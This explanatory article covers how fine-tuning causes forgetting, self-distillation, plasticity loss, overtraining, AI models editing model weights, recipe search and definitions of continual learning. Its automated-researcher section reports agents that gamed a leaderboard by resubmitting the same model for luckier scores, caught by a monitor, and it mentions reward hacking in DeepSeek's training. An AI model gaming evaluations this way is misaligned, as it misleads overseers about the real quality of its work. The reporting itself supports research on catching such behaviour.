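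Lai and colleagues had also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attributed this to wrong answers. RL trains the model to make them less likely, while SFT doesn't use them. Shenfeld's team tested this explanation by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. An RL method that didn't use wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which does. A method that used stored right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So in this experiment the benefit came from on-policy data.

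The evidence is weaker for language models than for the digit network. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in the language models, and the researchers tested no model close to the size of a commercial one. They also can't explain why changing a model's answers about chemistry should damage its answers about other subjects. Divergence may not fully explain forgetting either, since training on the pirate-voice answers in the off-model study must have changed the models' outputs a lot but did little harm to their maths.

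RL can also stay close to the starting model only if that model sometimes gets the answer right. Sampling a model's own guesses will not produce the name of a new chief executive. The developer has to use examples to teach new facts, or skills for which nobody can write a reward.

### Learning from examples on-policy

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, is meant to combine the two. It uses in-context learning to turn examples into on-policy training. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the question and an expert's answer, while another copy, the student, is given only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

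For example, a user asks for tomorrow's weather, and the expert's answer calls a forecast tool. The student gives a 60% probability to calling a tool for the current weather and 30% to the forecast tool. Having seen the expert's answer, the teacher gives these 5% and 90%. The researchers show that this kind of training is equivalent to RL with the reward:

r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, c is the expert's answer and y is what the student writes. The first term comes from the teacher and the second from the student. In the example, the forecast tool scores log(0.9/0.3), or +1.10, and the wrong tool scores log(0.05/0.6), or −2.48. Every token gets its own score, which avoids spreading one reward over a whole answer.

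The method works only if the teacher is good and stays close to the original model. On the tool-use questions, the model got 42% right by itself and 100% when it saw the expert's answer. The second score is less impressive because the right call was in the model's input, but Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

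They then trained the seven-billion-weight Qwen model on each of three skills separately. All figures are percentages, and the average over the tests of earlier abilities was 65.5 before training:

| New skill | Before | After SFT | After SDFT | Earlier abilities, SFT | Earlier abilities, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
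| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The SFT figures come from the settings that taught the new skill best, and gentler settings would probably have caused less forgetting. But when the researchers compared runs with different settings, SDFT still had the better trade-off between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. When they trained one model on the three skills in turn, it largely kept each skill while learning the next if they used SDFT, whereas with SFT, earlier skills declined as soon as training moved on.

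SDFT also helped models learn new facts. The researchers trained models on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which the original model knew nothing about. They also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. Models trained with SFT answered 80% of these correctly, and models trained with SDFT answered 98%. This is encouraging because fine-tuned models can often repeat a fact but not use it, though the facts came from only nine articles.

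The abstract's claim that a model can accumulate skills "without performance regression" is slightly too strong. The IFEval score still fell by 7.5 points after the chemistry training, and the paper says that some forgetting remains. The experiment also covered only three skills, far fewer than a deployed model would encounter in a year.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer to every question. SDFT also depends on how well the model learns from its input. It did worse than SFT on a model with three billion weights, but four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes starts answers with "Based on the text…", as the teacher does, although only the teacher is given the text. The researchers suppress this by ignoring the first few tokens in training. They also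 found it difficult to teach a model to reason at length if it didn't already do so, because SDFT favours behaviour close to the model's current behaviour.

*iSDFT* (2026) criticises SDFT for pushing the student all the way to the teacher's probabilities at every token, which it calls a "maximum-plasticity choice". The paper proposes a family of targets, with the teacher's own probabilities as one special case, so a developer could choose how far to move the student towards the teacher. If the teacher gives the forecast tool a probability of 90% and the student gives it 30%, the developer might aim for 60%. The objection is fair, because a teacher that has seen one expert's answer may also copy that expert's quirks. But with a more cautious target, the student may learn the new skill less well.

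### Losing the ability to learn

Forgetting lowers a network's score on old tasks, while loss of plasticity lowers the score it can reach on new tasks with the same amount of training. A network could have either problem without the other.

A small change to the toy model shows one way this can happen. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so let the output be:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

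Suppose earlier training has left the weights at (−1, −1). On the input (1, 0) the sum is −1, so the output is 0. If the target is 1, the error is large, but a small change to either weight leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weights. The same is true for any input with positive values. In a large network, a unit stuck like this no longer contributes to learning, and if enough units get stuck, the whole network learns less.

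In *Nature* in 2024, Dohare and colleagues showed that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose plasticity, until they learn no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random values prevented this. Replaying old examples would not revive a stuck unit, because they produce zero gradients there too. But resetting a little-used unit may erase something that the network rarely uses but should keep.

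Researchers have also linked loss of plasticity to weights growing too large and to units becoming duplicates of one another. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025), most of this work used small networks or reinforcement learning. A language model gets one long pre-training run and a few rounds of fine-tuning, so developers may rarely have encountered the problem. They would be more likely to encounter it if they updated the same model every day for years.

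### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

Springer and colleagues found that a better base model is not always better after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They took published copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from many points during pre-training. They then fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each.

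The base model kept improving throughout pre-training. But after fine-tuning, the version trained on three trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pre-training had brought no lasting benefit. When the model was instead fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pre-training still improved the new skill, but some older abilities declined more.

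They argue that this happens because longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, from scratch on four billion to 128 billion tokens. The saved OLMo copies came from a single run in which the step size shrank over time, so they differed in step size as well as in the amount of training. The new runs removed that difference because every model finished with a step size of zero.

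The team then added random noise of a fixed size to each model's weights and measured how much worse it became at predicting ordinary web text. The damage grew steadily with the length of pre-training. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so longer pre-training still helped the noisy models. Later the damage grew faster, and they got worse. With more noise, this reversal came earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

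Springer and colleagues also derive this in a simplified network with two layers and no non-linear steps. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. When it learns one more pattern, of strength σ, its loss after noise changes by roughly:

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

The network has d inputs, and γ is the size of the noise. The −σ² term is the reduction in loss from learning the pattern, and the other term is the loss added because noise can now disturb that pattern too. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 0.2. Learning a pattern of strength 1 then lowers the loss by 0.8, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Long pre-training learns weak patterns, and in this model learning them raises the loss once the weights are disturbed.

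A smaller learning rate reduces the damage because it changes the weights less, but the model may also learn the new task less well. Even when the team chose the best rate for each small model, extra pre-training eventually made fine-tuning on four of the six tasks more harmful to the model's general text prediction. It also worsened performance on the new task itself for two of the six.

The controlled experiments are good evidence that sensitivity rises in small models, but how much this matters for large ones is much less certain. The team saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B with up to three trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2,500 tokens per weight. If the same ratio applied to a model with seven billion weights, overtraining would start at about 17 trillion tokens, well beyond the test, but nobody has shown that the threshold scales this way. Meta came fairly close to that ratio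 when it trained Llama 3's eight-billion-weight version on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The team also left RL for future work. RL may do less damage to an overtrained model than SFT does if it changes the model's outputs less.

### Changing only a few weights

If fine-tuning does harm by disturbing the whole network, changing fewer weights might do less harm. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL changes only a small part of a model's weights while SFT changes most of them, which seemed to explain why models forget less with RL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal traced the small number of changed weights to rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. RL makes many such tiny changes. When the researchers repeated the training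 in a 32-bit format, the model performed equally well and the changes were no longer confined to a small part of the weights.

A deliberate edit to a few weights can still have a large effect. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model without gradient descent. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had often repeated itself until it ran out of space. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Astra studied the model's answers to practice problems and used Python to inspect and change the model's weights. It traced the repetition to one direction in layers 15 and 19, and adjusted 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business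 outlet Инк.

The figures before and after the edit, with the same settings for generating answers, were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition-style maths | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the improvement. Only 7% of the answers had been finishing, which kept the score low regardless of the model's ability, and Astra removed that fault. Astra didn't significantly raise the maths scores of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Ordinary algebra mistakes had no single source that an edit could remove.

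The GSM8K and IFEval results also served as a check for side effects, and they are somewhat reassuring. But a model that no longer gets stuck will do better on almost any test, which could hide some damage to other abilities. Neither test measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests or remembers rare facts. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of similar experiments by people.

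In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), four large models edited the weights of smaller models from three families to make them do six tasks, using a few examples of each. In most runs, the large model measured how putting the examples in the small model's input changed the small model's activations, then wrote that change into the small model's weights. Accuracy was similar to fine-tuning on the same examples, and the edits usually left the small model's prediction of ordinary text unchanged.

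But the edited models did worse when the wording of the question changed. The most compact edits used units that were almost inactive on other text and responded to the format of the prompt. This would explain both results, since such a unit rarely interferes with anything else but also stays inactive when a question looks different. The comparison with fine-tuning also slightly overstates how well the editors did. One editor did worse than fine-tuning once the researchers counted unfinished runs, and only the strongest kept up with fine-tuning when the editors could use only the given examples.

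A model may also be able to edit itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by the outlet's automated newsroom, describes a preprint by Fan, Liu and colleagues at six American universities. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model looked for changes to its own weights that would improve its maths, and could reverse any that didn't help. Eight sessions produced three edits, the best of which raised accuracy on held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Versions with four and nine billion weights made random changes that damaged them. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can keep adding edits without undoing the earlier ones.

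## Why fine-tuning methods are found by experiment

Developers choose fine-tuning recipes mostly by trial and error, which is also how the Qwen model edited its own weights. Theory can explain some failures afterwards and sometimes rule out an option, but developers can rarely use it to predict which of two recipes will produce the better model. The tests they use to compare recipes are noisy, and no single score measures everything they want. AI systems can now run this search themselves, and on some well-defined problems they have found better methods than those experienced researchers proposed.

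### One recipe, stage by stage

A team usually starts with a recipe that works. To test a change, such as a new source of data, the team trains one model with the change and one without it, runs both through the same tests, and keeps the change if the scores improve enough. This kind of comparison, which changes one part and holds the rest fixed, is called an ablation. Full runs are expensive, so teams do most ablations on small models or short runs and hope the results hold for full runs.

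Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made a coding model this way. It first had to choose a base model, and compared three open ones:

| Base model | Coding questions answered correctly | Error in reconstructing an edited file | Total loss on Cursor's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
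| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Lower is better in the last two columns, so DeepSeek's model did best on two of the three tests. Cursor chose Kimi, citing its strong general performance and how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the base models' scores as coding agents, because RL changes those scores so much that they are a poor guide to the final model.

The next stage was more pre-training, mostly on code, followed by a short round of SFT. To check that this would help RL, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of extra pre-training, then gave each the same SFT and RL. The versions with a lower loss on Cursor's code earned a higher reward after the same number of RL steps. This is useful because loss is much easier to forecast than reward. But the result comes from three versions of one model, and Springer and colleagues'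 work on overtraining suggests that the relationship may not hold with enough additional pre-training.

RL involved many smaller decisions, including these:

| Option | Decision | Cursor's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing each answer's update by its length | Dropped | Biases the length of answers |
| Dividing rewards by their spread within a group | Dropped | Magnifies trivial differences |
| Ignoring attempts that hit the length limit | Not adopted | No benefit in small tests |
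| Having the model summarise its own work on long tasks | Kept | Fewer errors and fewer tokens |
| Fast approximate arithmetic when converting to a 4-bit format | Dropped | Training broke down after about 100 steps |
| The same shortcut with an 8-bit format | Kept | No breakdown so far |

An engineer might have guessed that rounding errors would matter more with four bits than with eight, but only a training run could show that one shortcut made training fail and the other did no harm. Cursor reports most of these results without numbers, so outsiders can't judge how large the effects were.

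Cursor's team also watched for unplanned behaviour. The model sometimes left long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team occasionally added new rewards during training to correct this.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The recipe as a whole worked on those tasks, but the comparison can't show how much each part contributed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's software, but its maker reported 73.0%, so the improvement was either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi score is used.

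### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

Cursor took its first two decisions about RL from a study of R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without SFT. Its results had surprised many researchers in January 2025. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company rewarded its base model for correct final answers in the right format and left the reasoning unconstrained. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (An early commentary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives 71.0% for the final score.)

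The answers also grew longer, and the model began to interrupt itself with "wait" and recheck its work. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment" and presented this behavior as reasoning that emerged from the right incentives.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this account by giving 500 maths questions to the same base model before any RL. The model already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. RL had therefore strengthened a behaviour from pre-training, and that behaviour may not explain the gain in accuracy.

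They also found a partial explanation for the longer answers in DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO. For each problem, GRPO gives attempt i this credit:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r is the list of rewards for the group of attempts, and std is their standard deviation. GRPO then divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers both get a credit of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The algorithm therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, and wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer.

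Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem, because it can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones. If half of the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0, the credits are +1 and −1. Now suppose every attempt is correct, but half lose 0.01 for untidy style. The credits are again +1 and −1, so training pushes as hard for tidiness as it did for correctness. Cursor dropped the division for this reason.

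Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in several popular implementations of PPO, some older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried over the habit of dividing by length from pre-training, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

The gain in accuracy has held up better than the explanation of how it arose. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant improvements from RL without SFT across a range of open base models. But Liu and colleagues also showed that a replication can easily overstate its gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when it was given only the question, and 0.0% when the question was placed in DeepSeek's prompt template. RL that started from the template could therefore appear to teach the model maths while largely restoring the ability that the template had disrupted.

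Researchers still disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model solved more problems on the first attempt after RL, but slightly fewer when given 1,024 attempts at each. At Cursor, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose throughout training. The models, tasks and training recipes all differed, so both findings could be right.

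### Why theory seldom settles a choice

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. To make a usable product, DeepSeek returned to the same base model and alternated SFT with RL, starting with a few thousand readable examples. Scores after each stage, in percent, were:

| Test | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
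| AIME maths | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Editing code (Aider) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

A developer who tested the model after the first supervised fine-tuning stage would have found it worse than R1-Zero at maths, coding and factual recall, and might well have dropped that stage. The stage's value became clear only after further training. The model's science score remained below R1-Zero's, so whether the final recipe is better depends partly on how much the developer cares about science.

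The order of the stages matters because each one changes the model that the next one trains. RL can reinforce only what the model already tries, and SFT changes what it tries. DeepSeek suspected that human-written examples lead the model to try too narrow a range of approaches, since people often leave out their checking and false starts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also concluded that starting from a model with conventional SFT may limit the reasoning that RL develops. DeepSeek still used examples so that people could read the model's output.

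Even ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possible fine-tuning recipes. A team can test each choice separately with ten extra runs, but it will miss any two changes that help only in combination. Most settings also have more than two possible values. PPO usually clips its probability ratio to within about 0.2 of 1, but in R1's first RL stage DeepSeek set that limit to 10, which allows ratios of up to 11. It reports that lower limits hurt performance and higher ones could make training unstable.

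Theory can still help with some settings. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, call the training of reasoning models "usually unstable and unpredictable" and derive a rule for the step size η and the number of attempts per problem, N. Under some assumptions, the gain in accuracy per attempt is:

E = (η/N)·μₚ − (η/N)²·μₙ

The constants μₚ and μₙ don't depend on η or N. For example, if μₚ is 1 and μₙ is 2, the gain is highest when η/N is 0.25, and training does harm when it is above 0.5. This explains why a smaller step or more attempts can stabilize a run. But the best ratio differs between problems and may change during training, so a developer can't simply calculate it beforehand. The practical advice is to lower η/N when RL fails or gets stuck.

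The same researchers tried other teams' recipes on a Qwen model with only half a billion weights. Trained with Khatri and colleagues' recipe, which was developed on much larger models, the model scored 5.8% on 200 held-out maths problems. It scored 5.6% with plain GRPO and 14.2% with the researchers' own method. On a test of general reasoning, it scored 5.4% with Khatri and colleagues' recipe and 8.4% with plain GRPO. A team may not tune a rival's recipe as carefully as its own, but the results suggest that a recipe may not transfer to a very different model.

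Even with a perfect theory of training, people would have to make some choices themselves, such as how much accuracy to give up for readability. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. An ablation showed that the reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

### When the test can't tell two recipes apart

A test score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. If a model has a true accuracy of p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error is:

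SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 4 points either side of the score. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 8,400 questions.

Testing both models on the same questions makes them easier to compare, because only the questions on which they differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose that on a 500-question test, a new recipe gets 30 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right, so its score is 2 points higher. If the recipes were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in five. Many changes to a recipe improve a model by less than 2 points.

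Training adds its own randomness, so two runs of the same recipe can give different results if the order of the data or the answers sampled from the model differ. Khatri and colleagues measured this once by repeating a run, but few teams can afford to do so for every ablation.

Testing many changes makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, and each score has independent noise with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. A team that keeps the highest-scoring change from each round of tests will slowly add changes that do nothing to its recipe, and will struggle to tell which ones to remove.

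Teams can reduce some of the noise by repeating a test, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers. *CoScale-RL* ran its test sets up to 128 times. On a set of only 19 problems, it reports a score of 7.6% with a standard deviation of 0.53 points. But repetition doesn't make those 19 problems more representative, and a model that reliably solved one more of them would gain more than 5 points.

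### Automated researchers

If finding a recipe takes many trials that each take little compute, an AI system might do the work faster than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each group of agents tried to correct one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model. The ten kinds included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and following instructions hidden in a document.

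Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap between its original score and a perfect score it had closed, so going from 60% to 90% counted as three quarters. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, so closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another counted as 40%, and no progress on any one benchmark gave a total of zero. It also rejected models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

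The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours, and the top method for each also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. In one check, a method optimised for a single benchmark didn't generalise, so using several benchmarks seems to have mattered.

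For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours on proposals for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the participants saw no results that they could use to revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so it was probably inflated by chance. If 150 equally good methods each had a standard error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

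The agents' lead over humans depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas. But it also says that Claude's best method did only "20% better" than the best human proposal. The second comparison is more informative for a developer, who would use the best idea available rather than an average one.

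Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the tests. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers excluded the cheating attempts from the reported methods.

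In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, training on a set of about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already had some supervised training on good behaviour. Sonnet also optimised for the same automated audit that produced the final scores, and that audit covered only the ten behaviours. Nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

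A version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the evidence better because it drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized".

### Better recipes or better understanding

Before each run, the agents had to write a short paper explaining the method and the reason for it. These papers record what the agents tried, but even when a method scores well, the stated reason may still be wrong. The agents also found few new kinds of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Their methods became more complicated over time, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complicated ones didn't consistently score higher.

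Because Liu and colleagues identified why wrong answers grew longer under GRPO, Cursor could apply their correction to a different model and a different kind of task. If they had found only that one version of the algorithm scored higher on maths, Cursor would have had much less reason to expect the same in coding. Faster search could still help researchers find such explanations by giving them more results to explain, though the agents' task didn't reward explanations.

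Trial and error may become less important in fine-tuning, as it did in pre-training. Developers had to find good pre-training settings for large models by experiment until Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws in 2020. They fitted those laws to the results of many training runs, without a deep theory of why networks learn. Researchers have now fitted curves for RL too, and Cursor's link between loss and later reward is another step in this direction. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, which could save many runs even if nobody understood its predictions.

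But researchers could keep using the same measure, the loss, while they worked out how to predict pre-training results, whereas the measure of success in fine-tuning keeps changing. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench require changes to more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first, because programmers now give agents bigger jobs. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek couldn't build a reward reliable enough for long training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

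Better scaling laws will probably reduce the number of runs a developer needs to raise a given score, especially when a program can check the answers. But the developer can't use them to determine whether that score still measures what users want, so open-ended work will probably still require experiments. Users' needs can also change after the developer has frozen the weights and released the model.

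## What online learning is, and whether the weights must change

After release, a language model encounters information that its developers could not have trained it on, such as a company's new refund policy. Software around the model can store this information and put it in the model's input, so the system can learn some things while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn this way. In tests so far, each method of learning has handled some kinds of change and failed at others. Methods that change the weights have not been shown to be clearly better, partly because few tests have compared them with methods that leave the weights fixed.

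### The terms

Continual learning means gaining competence over a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier competence. This definition doesn't specify which part of the system has to change. Some researchers use a stricter definition, such as "sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons" (Asawa, 2026, in the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*). A system that needs thousands of examples to learn one refund policy doesn't meet that stricter definition.

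Online learning is continual learning in which a deployed system updates from a stream of data as the data arrives. The term comes from an older mathematical field, which Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, describe briefly. The learner sees examples one at a time, and researchers compare its results with the best choice anyone could have made in hindsight. The gap is the regret:

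Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ ℓₜ(θ)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on example t, and θₜ is the learner's state when it receives that example. The second term is the total loss of the best single state, chosen after seeing every example. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about refunds, and the company changes its policy after the first 50. The best fixed answer is wrong on 50 questions. A chatbot that makes 10 mistakes while it adjusts has a regret of 10 − 50 = −40. A fixed baseline is too easy to beat when the correct answers change, which is one reason to measure continual learning differently.

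In periodic retraining, the developer collects data for days or months, trains the model offline, tests it and releases new weights. In-context learning changes no weights and ends when the information leaves the model's input. External memory is a store outside the model, such as a file of notes. Software copies items from it into the input, so it works through in-context learning. For example, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Claude's memory system keeps information from users' chats in a separate database and consults it as it would an attached file.

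*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from UC Berkeley and elsewhere, describes all of these updates with one rule:

θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Dₖ is the new data at stage k, and Uₖ is the update method. In this rule, θ stands for everything the system carries forward, not only the weights. The update may train the weights, rewrite the model's instructions, add a note to a file, attach an adapter or do nothing. Retraining from scratch does not fit this rule, because it discards θₖ₋₁ and trains on all the data, old and new.

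### Hard cases

| System | What changes | How long the change lasts | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that saves notes | Text outside the model | Until somebody deletes the notes | Continual, through external memory |
| Model retrained nightly from its current weights | Weights that all users share | Until later training overwrites it | Continual, by periodic retraining |
| Model retrained nightly from scratch | Weights that all users share | Until the next release | Periodic retraining only |
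| Personal adapter, updated after each conversation | Added weights for one user | Until later training overwrites it | Continual and online |
| Model that adjusts some weights as it reads, then resets them | A few weights | One input | Online, within that input |

The chatbot's notes count as continual learning only if they improve its later work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests consist of questions about a history the system has been given. Such tests can show that the system can find information in its records, but usually not that it has gained a new ability. For example, a chatbot needs only memory to recall a customer's name, but if it uses notes on ten failed refunds to process the eleventh correctly, it has also learned something.

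Nightly retraining differs from online learning only in how often the model is updated. If a user corrects the model at noon, a nightly update can't help her that afternoon, but an update every minute probably could. Cursor's system, with several releases a day, is in between.

Whether the weights change and whether the learning lasts are separate questions, although people often treat them as one. In the last row, the weights change but the next user still gets the original model. The chatbot with notes can keep what it learns for years without any change to its weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also separates the two questions, classifying tests by when an update happens, which part of the system it changes and how the system computes it.

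### Backward and forward transfer

To find out what a system keeps and what it loses, researchers test it on every task after every stage. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after stage i, where stage 0 is the system before any update. For K tasks, the Berkeley study uses two measures:

Backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)), for k from 1 to K − 1

Forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)), for k from 2 to K

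Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own stage and the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer is the average head start that earlier tasks give on a task before the system trains on it. With two invented tasks, the scores might be:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 40 | 30 |
| After stage 1 | 70 | 36 |
| After stage 2 | 55 | 65 |

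The score on Task 1 fell from 70 to 55, so backward transfer is −15. The score on Task 2 rose from 30 to 36 before its own training stage began, so forward transfer is +6.

Neither measure uses the final score of 65 on task 2 or the starting score of 40 on task 1. A system that never learns therefore gets a backward transfer of 0, which indicates no forgetting. A negative value isn't always bad. If task 1 tests the old refund policy, a good system should start failing those questions once the policy changes. Researchers have to separate facts that changed from facts that didn't, which turned out to be difficult.

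### Eight methods and four kinds of change

The Berkeley study used these definitions to compare methods that researchers usually test separately. It applied all eight to Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off:

| Family | Methods | What the system carries to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA, ACE | Rewritten instructions (GEPA) or a playbook of advice (ACE) |
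| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights |
| Compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | Text compressed into stored activations (Cartridges) or into a small part of the weights (In-place TTT) |

In this version of SDFT, the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage, which pulls the student towards its earlier behaviour. The results are therefore not a direct test of the method Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. SDPO trains the model to prefer its own higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones.

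The first kind of change was a new subject. The model trained on 500 questions about using tools, then 500 about company finances, then 500 about biology. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed a similar pattern. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects. SDPO also finished above its starting scores in finance and biology. The compression methods showed no steady improvement.

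Some of GEPA's loss may not have been forgetting. Each subject required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so instructions rewritten for biology could make an otherwise correct finance answer fail. Chance could also have affected the results, because the tool-use test had only 50 questions, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

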